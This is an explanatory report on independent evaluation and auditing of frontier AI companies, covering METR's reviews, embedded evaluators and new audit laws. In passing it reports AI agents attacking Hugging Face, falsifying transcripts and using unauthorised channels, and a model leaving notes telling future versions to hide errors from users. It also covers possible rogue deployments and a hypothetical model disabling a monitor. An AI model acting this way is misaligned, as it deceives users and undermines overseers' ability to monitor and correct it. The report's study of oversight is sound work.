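In fact, three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had misunderstood the question or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15. Contacting only the people who gave alarming answers left room for motivated reasoning. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had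 pressed anyone hard.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes other problems with the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have chosen it. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it would use the results to help rule a higher danger level in or out, and described the abilities in the crucial table as ones "that we don't expect to see". METR had also found in earlier experiments that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their own work.

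The reasoning from the survey to the conclusion had gaps too. AI might greatly accelerate research by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction. Anthropic also did not explicitly argue that danger would appear in AI research before it appeared in fields such as biology.

METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR still agreed with the claim, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model doing so.

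These two judgements are compatible, because rejecting an argument for safety only removes a reason for reassurance. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% estimate that Opus 4.6 could do the researcher's job. Suppose the survey had a 99% chance of giving a reassuring result if the model could not do the job, and an 80% chance if it could. The reassuring result then lowers the estimate only to about 4.1%, and rejecting the survey returns it to 5%. Now suppose there was a 90% chance that people would have noticed such a capable model in public use. The lack of reports lowers the estimate from 4.1% to about 0.4%, so nearly all the reassurance comes from evidence outside the survey.

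However, evidence from months of public use comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It published its review on 8 May, about three months after the release, and the review did not apply to Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

METR also published a second version of this review, in which it assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey count and describe the software improvements as "modest". Those changes would remove two objections but leave most of the criticism in place. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both this review and the one in March, but did not use it. A veto would have been hard to hide, because METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way. However, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in both reviews,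 and nobody knows what the company would have done if METR had concluded that the risk was high.

### Four companies and one report

In these reviews, METR criticised arguments that Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead gathered evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote its own assessment. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored those models.

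METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which parts of its confidential information METR could publish. METR itself wrote the public report, and the companies had no right to approve it. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly resistant to the companies' security and monitoring. It expected possible rogue deployments to become substantially more resistant within months.

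The companies kept some influence even without control of the text. Any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR told readers about removed information only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting details were removed without a note.

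METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but companies give it free access to their models. A company that dislikes a report could refuse to take part in the next one, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026.

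### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an outside analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist did the work, and they described their terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI did not pay them. It could remove confidential information from their report, and the reviewers also edited the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

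OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The extra visits mattered because the first set of records was incomplete, and the investigators substantially revised their report after seeing more. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, most of them very long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Spending ten seconds on each message or file would have taken three people nearly 11 hours a day for all six days, before they read any transcripts.

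The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR (2026) warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and that their work was hard to check. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. In March, METR had advised Anthropic to use several different AI models for important reviews, to reduce the risk that one would miss something or collude.

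The records were also not entirely trustworthy, because at least 96 transcripts contained steps that the agents under investigation had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out others that were harder to detect.

OpenAI also limited what the investigators examined. It set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and its own systems remained under attack after 13 July. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. Readers therefore learned much more about what the agents did and why than about whether OpenAI should have stopped them.

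Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study". The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators had themselves described most of the limits the magazine raised. OpenAI has since agreed to longer placements, which would give reviewers more time to check what their AI tools produce.

### When the company supplies the evidence

A reviewer in METR's position can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. It can also tell readers whether the company has hidden anything important in the confidential passages.

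| Review | Who wrote the risk argument or findings | Company's power over the review |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Anthropic | Checked the review before publication; changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Anthropic | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR | Could withhold its own information or leave silently |
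| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | METR and Redwood staff | Set the dates; could redact confidential information |

It is much harder to check whether the evidence is true and complete. For the pilot report, Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The estimates supported the argument that Opus 4 was not dramatically different from its predecessors. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep them confidential but could not directly verify them.

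Several of METR's criticisms depended on facts Anthropic had volunteered, such as the flawed experiment and the employee who never answered the survey question. A less candid company might have received a better review. When it announced its pilot review, METR said it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

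Other evidence offers some protection. METR's own tests helped it judge Opus 4.6 without relying on the survey, and private interviews could expose a false answer if enough employees took part. Wider access would also help. The AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI employee, who argues that reviewers in nuclear power and aviation get access to systems whose owners also care about their intellectual property. Her comparison answers the objection about trade secrets, but nuclear and aviation regulators can also refuse a licence, whereas METR needs an invitation.

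Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

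## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

METR did examine part of that August report. By the time it published its review, six of its staff were embedded evaluators at Anthropic, with company laptops and office space. Embedded evaluators are outside reviewers who work inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff.

A visiting reviewer mostly sees what the company thinks to provide. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research got fuller records of the Hugging Face attack only after pointing out gaps. An evaluator who stays for months and can search the company's files is more likely to notice what is missing.

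### Two pledges and an accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models behaved as intended. Sam Altman pledged the same access at OpenAI that day.

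Both companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei wanted them to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

In late September the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify how such a review should work. A company could arguably keep this promise by hiring an auditor for a week to read documents the company had selected, which would give the auditor far less access than an employee has.

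### The evaluators' five conditions

A group of organisations that test AI systems published its own terms on 18 September. More than 100 people signed the open letter at first, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and more than 200 had signed by October. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make a payment depend on what they find.
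2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
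4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for an unflattering result, for example by suing them, and their funding would survive such a result.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who assess risk at the company, including private conversations with staff. Customers' data can stay closed to them.

The first condition allows a company to pay its evaluator a flat fee. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents on a fixed fee still favoured their clients, so this condition alone would leave some bias. The fourth condition helps more, because an evaluator with secure funding doesn't need the company's next contract.

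The third condition has a large exception. Much of the evidence about how a company trains its models is intellectual property, and it can also be the best evidence about the models' risks.

Several signatories work for organisations that hope to do this kind of evaluation, including METR and the research non-profit Transluce, so they have an interest in wide access and secure funding. But the conditions closely resemble those that national audit offices endorsed in 2007, before anyone was negotiating with an AI company.

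### Accenture, paid by Anthropic

Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter appeared. Faculty would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promised access "comparable to an employee's", so that evaluators could observe models during training and talk to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

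Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic said money for such work should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Accenture may also evaluate other AI companies and that Anthropic may add other evaluators.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group built around Anthropic's Claude models and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them (Anthropic, 2025). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that this partnership conflicts with the open letter's condition about other commercial business.

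Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt Claude. If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous, Accenture would upset a client and make its own product harder to sell. Paying for the evaluation with a flat fee or from a pool would not change that.

Anthropic justifies the choice by saying that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. That is a good reason to ask for Accenture's advice, but a weaker one for relying on its verdict. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among its criteria for an evaluator, meaning no equity in the company under evaluation and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture is so large that losing Anthropic's business probably wouldn't do the firm much harm, though the managers of the joint group might consider the loss more serious.

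### The dispute over publication

Before agreeing on any details, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators freedom to publish. Reuters reported in October that both companies had then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that the companies still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals.

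One of the two people described other precautions under discussion. Company employees might watch the evaluators at work, which would make it hard for staff to speak frankly. An evaluator embedded at one company might also not be allowed to work at another at the same time, which would stop secrets from spreading but prevent the evaluator from comparing the two companies' practices.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

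These replies are consistent with much of what the sources described. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a company may not need that power if it can remove the evidence for a conclusion. Reuters also saw a contract between an AI company and an evaluator that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

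Rumman Chowdhury, who had earlier criticised companies for grading themselves, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood had acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings, but their admission shows that an evaluator can soften a report without any request from the company, as Southwood's group did with its advice on BSE.

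By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened, according to one of Reuters' sources. A week later the company announced its agreement with METR.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's six staff have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

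METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR has similar publication rights and wider access.

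Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Starting a new evaluator on a small job is reasonable, but SecureBio now has something to gain from a review that Anthropic likes, and Anthropic alone decides whether to expand its role. Anthropic could avoid this by announcing beforehand what an evaluator has to do to get a larger role, such as keeping secrets and meeting deadlines.

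According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot remove its inspectors.

### The first results

On 5 November METR published two results of its work with this deeper access. One was its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR was able to publish this second judgement even though it was not reassuring for Anthropic.

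The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

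That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors. It also means redaction will be heaviest on the subject METR was there to assess. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are.

METR added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. This makes the redactions more serious than if the evidence clearly supported one conclusion, because another expert might interpret it differently, and nobody else outside Anthropic had the same access. A second evaluator with the same files could check METR's conclusions for readers without revealing any secrets.

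### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It offered each of them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

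Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI had already found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

METR plans to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR chooses what to look for, but only within that run and with the access and resources the two sides agree on. It also intends to test OpenAI's monitors under a separate agreement, which was still preliminary in November.

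Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. They will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but a firm that helps fix a training run is poorly placed to judge that run afterwards.

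| Agreement | Access to systems and staff | Money and other ties | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Employee-like access promised in September, but narrower than METR's in October | Anthropic pays; joint business group built around Claude | Narrower rights than METR's |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see; staff encouraged to share information | METR's own funds | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
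| Apollo at OpenAI | Material on four agreed claims; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact evidence and controls the use of staff interviews |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from one large training run | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | After redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models in training | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

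### Reading a report with gaps

Apollo has published unusually detailed terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on what training rewards and one on tests, internal use and detection. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke models to attempt it.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
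- If a model planned it, its reasoning would give it away.

Suppose Apollo is checking the third claim and finds a log in which a model switched off a monitor. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact the log because it reveals how the monitor works, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. If Apollo did so, readers would still see its conclusion and an explanation of how the missing evidence affects it. They would know a problem existed but would have to trust Apollo about how serious it was.

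The rule against hiding bad news is hard to enforce because an unfavourable finding about a secret system nearly always contains some confidential detail. OpenAI could sincerely object to that detail and still be glad that removing it weakens the finding. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction is therefore more useful than OpenAI's promise about its motives.

The assessment will have a different gap if OpenAI never provides the logs for August. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. Apollo will list the questions it could not assess. If nobody outside OpenAI checked August, readers should treat the third claim as untested for that month, which is neither evidence of a problem nor reassurance.

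Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitors were off for a whole weekend. Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI formally attests that it is true. The rule has some merit, since the engineer could be mistaken, and an attestation is better evidence than one person's memory because OpenAI takes responsibility for it. But asking OpenAI to confirm such a specific fact may reveal who told Apollo.

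If OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's statement, Apollo can report that. How much a reader can infer from the refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses to confirm damaging statements and how often it refuses to confirm harmless ones. It might refuse to confirm a harmless statement to protect a trade secret. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that the statement is damaging, and that OpenAI refuses to confirm 60% of damaging statements and 20% of harmless ones. In 100 such cases, it would refuse to confirm 6 damaging statements and 18 harmless ones, so a refusal raises the chance that the statement is damaging from 10% to 25%.

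If OpenAI refused harmless statements as often as damaging ones, readers would learn nothing from a refusal and the figure would stay at 10%. A company with something to hide could therefore protect itself by refusing routinely. Apollo could discourage this by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many it received.

Apollo can suggest employees it would like to meet, but OpenAI selects them. If someone who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer who is afraid of her manager would probably not approach Apollo, and neither Apollo nor the report's readers would know what they had missed.

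The benefit of an approved list is that the people on it know they may talk to Apollo. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had asked for such clear rules on working with outsiders. But the open letter asked for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, and a worried employee who is not on the list has no right to one.

### Does OpenAI's access meet its pledge?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Slack would be especially useful to an assessor because staff write there without expecting outsiders to read it, so it can show what worried them before an incident.

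Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. He has a personal dispute with the company, but the published terms support his main point. Apollo's staff will see material about four claims, chosen models and fixed periods, whereas an employee assessing risk could check other files if they suspected a problem.

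OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI is right that there is no agreed standard, and Anthropic said the same in September. The lack of a standard explains why terms differ between companies, but not why OpenAI's terms are narrower than its own pledge. The open letter had been public for two months, and Anthropic had shown a month earlier that wider access was possible. Security would have been a better argument for OpenAI. One of its engineers had been arrested in October on suspicion of planting a recording device, and a company in that position might reasonably give outsiders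 access gradually.

Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. He thought the agreements plausibly satisfied the accord. He still welcomed them, because OpenAI had chosen credible partners when it did not have to choose any. Apollo described the pilot as a first step towards broader rights.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. This is a reason to let evaluators also examine training and everyday use, to see what a model did outside tests. But even an evaluator with access to every file could still fail to predict what the next model will do.

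### The evaluators' own ties

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives and funds its own work at Anthropic. Critics still question its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reported.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a broader version of this criticism about the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Many of them grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good and has given heavily to work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was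 a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another AI organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy.

Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a staff member's conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He suggests imagining that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity funded by their investors paid for the environmental inspectors, whom few people would then call independent.

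His evidence shows that the ties exist, but he gives no example of a finding that they changed. He says he used AI extensively to prepare his diagrams of the connections, and he asks readers to report mistakes. The ties could influence an evaluator in either direction. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains from a reassuring report, while a donor who gives money because he fears AI may be more pleased by an alarming one. METR has produced both kinds of result, since it has agreed that risks were low and has also rejected a company's argument for that conclusion.

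Former employees of AI companies are also among the few people who can recognise a misleading answer about a training run. An evaluator could treat them like the European Food Safety Authority's "hearing experts", who answer questions but do not write the opinion.

Readers could learn more about the effect of these ties if several evaluators with different funders studied the same question at the same company, as economists did when they compared different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Neither company has arranged this. OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different task, and at Anthropic only METR has the highest level of access.

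## Rules for choosing, paying and licensing AI auditors

METR examines Anthropic's models because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic can invite somebody else next year. A government could take that choice away by appointing the auditors itself. By December 2026, Illinois had passed a law that will require yearly audits from 2028 but lets each company hire its own auditor.

### Six ways to arrange an audit

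The main proposals differ in who chooses the assessor, who pays, and what the assessor loses if a reassuring result turns out to be wrong.

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited private auditor | The AI company | The AI company | Accreditation and clients |
| Licensed verification organisation | The AI company, from a list of licence holders | The AI company | Its licence and clients |
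| Auditor assigned by a regulator | The regulator | The company, through a fixed fee or levy | Future assignments |
| Pooled fund | The fund | All the companies together, perhaps with donors | Future assignments |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Reputation |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer assesses the company that buys its policy | The AI company, through its premium | Money, up to the limit of the policy |

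A licensed verification organisation develops the standards it checks companies against, whereas an accredited auditor applies standards that somebody else has written. The state decides what outcome it wants, such as a very low chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and the verifiers compete to find good ways of checking for it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces this idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball, whose version the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters expect private verifiers to understand the technology better than legislators do, and they expect competition to keep the verifiers' methods current.

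But the verifiers' customers are the companies they assess, so competition could favour lenient verifiers unless the state notices and withdraws their licences.

Having a regulator assign the auditor removes this problem, as it did in the Gujarat experiment. Under a version of this in the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model. A government institute such as Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't depend on the companies for money, but it tests their unreleased models by agreement with them. Governments also have their own interests, since they buy AI companies' products and want those companies to invest in their countries.

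### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, describes how private audits could work. Auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside uses it.

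The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more unpublished information and less reliance on its statements | Recommended soon for the most advanced companies |
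| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that its monitors were on during every internal test. An auditor at the lowest level might read the company's description of the monitors and try them out. At the next level, the auditor might search the logs and interview the staff who ran the tests. At the highest level, the auditor would also have to confirm that the logs were genuine and complete. METR had to assume good faith when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report, so its review was far from the highest level.

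Auditors would get more access at higher levels of assurance. The paper's list of what they could examine includes the model's internals, the training process, records of management decisions, staff interviews and the company's use of its computing power, which could reveal an undisclosed training run. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive for any outsider to read, although the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

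Auditors would also list the conditions under which their conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when any of those conditions changed. For example, a finding about Claude Opus 4.6 could lapse when Anthropic introduced a more capable model.

The paper calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and for a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction. Standard contracts are meant to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They would prevent a company from negotiating softer terms, but it could still pick a firm with a reputation for leniency. The paper also calls for alternatives to payment by the company to be "urgently explored", but doesn't require them before auditing begins.

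The proposal relies partly on a non-profit "auditor of auditors", which would hold auditors to government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. It is modelled on the board that has inspected the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. It could reread a sample of audits each year, which would catch a reviewer as careless as QinetiQ was with the Nimrod.

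Some co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company. Their organisations could gain from a rule requiring audits. The paper says that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. The House had passed the Senate's text 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which lists no House amendments. The law applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations.

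From January 2028, each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and forbids any payment that depends on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so a court may have to decide whether the term covers a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture.

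The auditor has a right to all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor must describe any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The auditor must also report whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, which investigators usually examine only after an accident.

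The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify them. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. The act gives them no clear right to an unredacted copy. Its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, because the act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public-records requests.

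If an auditor finds that a company tested a model after release, having promised to test every model beforehand, the attorney general could sue the company for breaking its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the audit rule covers. A bad audit doesn't stop the company from using or selling the model.

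The audit also depends heavily on the company's own promises. The company sets the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, so a company with lax thresholds could pass. The company can also be penalised for breaking its framework, which gives it a reason to promise little.

### What happened to California's SB 813

California's bill on verification organisations, SB 813, became law in 2026, although *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that it failed that year. The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), shows that the governor approved the bill and the secretary of state filed it on 9 September 2026, as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes.

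The confusion may come from how much the bill changed. In an earlier version, the attorney general would have designated the private bodies, and developers that met their standards would have gained protection from lawsuits. The final law doesn't include that protection. A court can consider an audit as evidence but isn't bound by it.

California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating verification organisations and procedures for suspending or removing them. Companies don't have to hire a verification organisation, but those that do can pay it market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The organisation must be free of the company's control and report any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature each year.

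The governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 2029, only auditors registered with the state may sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final law doesn't mention this. The hope of a later job can influence auditors even if they don't negotiate for one during the audit.

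A Connecticut law signed in 2026 requires the state's consumer-protection department to run a verification pilot with up to five approved organisations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). These organisations would check companies' compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. A certificate would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The company would typically choose and pay its verifier.

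### Rules in Brussels and Washington

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. They can skip this if a model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens a company's motive to help the field grow.

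| | EU code | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an outside review compulsory? | For signatories, with exceptions | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The company | The company | The company, from verifiers the state has designated |
| Who pays? | Normally the company | The company | The company |
| Who sees the findings? | The EU's AI Office, where confidentiality allows | The public and the state, after redaction | No rule on publishing individual audits |
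| What can follow a bad finding? | Under the AI Act, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or an order to withdraw the model | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Use as evidence in a lawsuit; no penalty under this law |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The European Commission can also take a model off the market, so the European rules are much stronger than Illinois's after a bad finding, even though the company still picks the evaluator.

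The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations. These organisations would audit the companies' risk management and report directly to federal overseers, but each developer would usually still choose and pay its own verifier.

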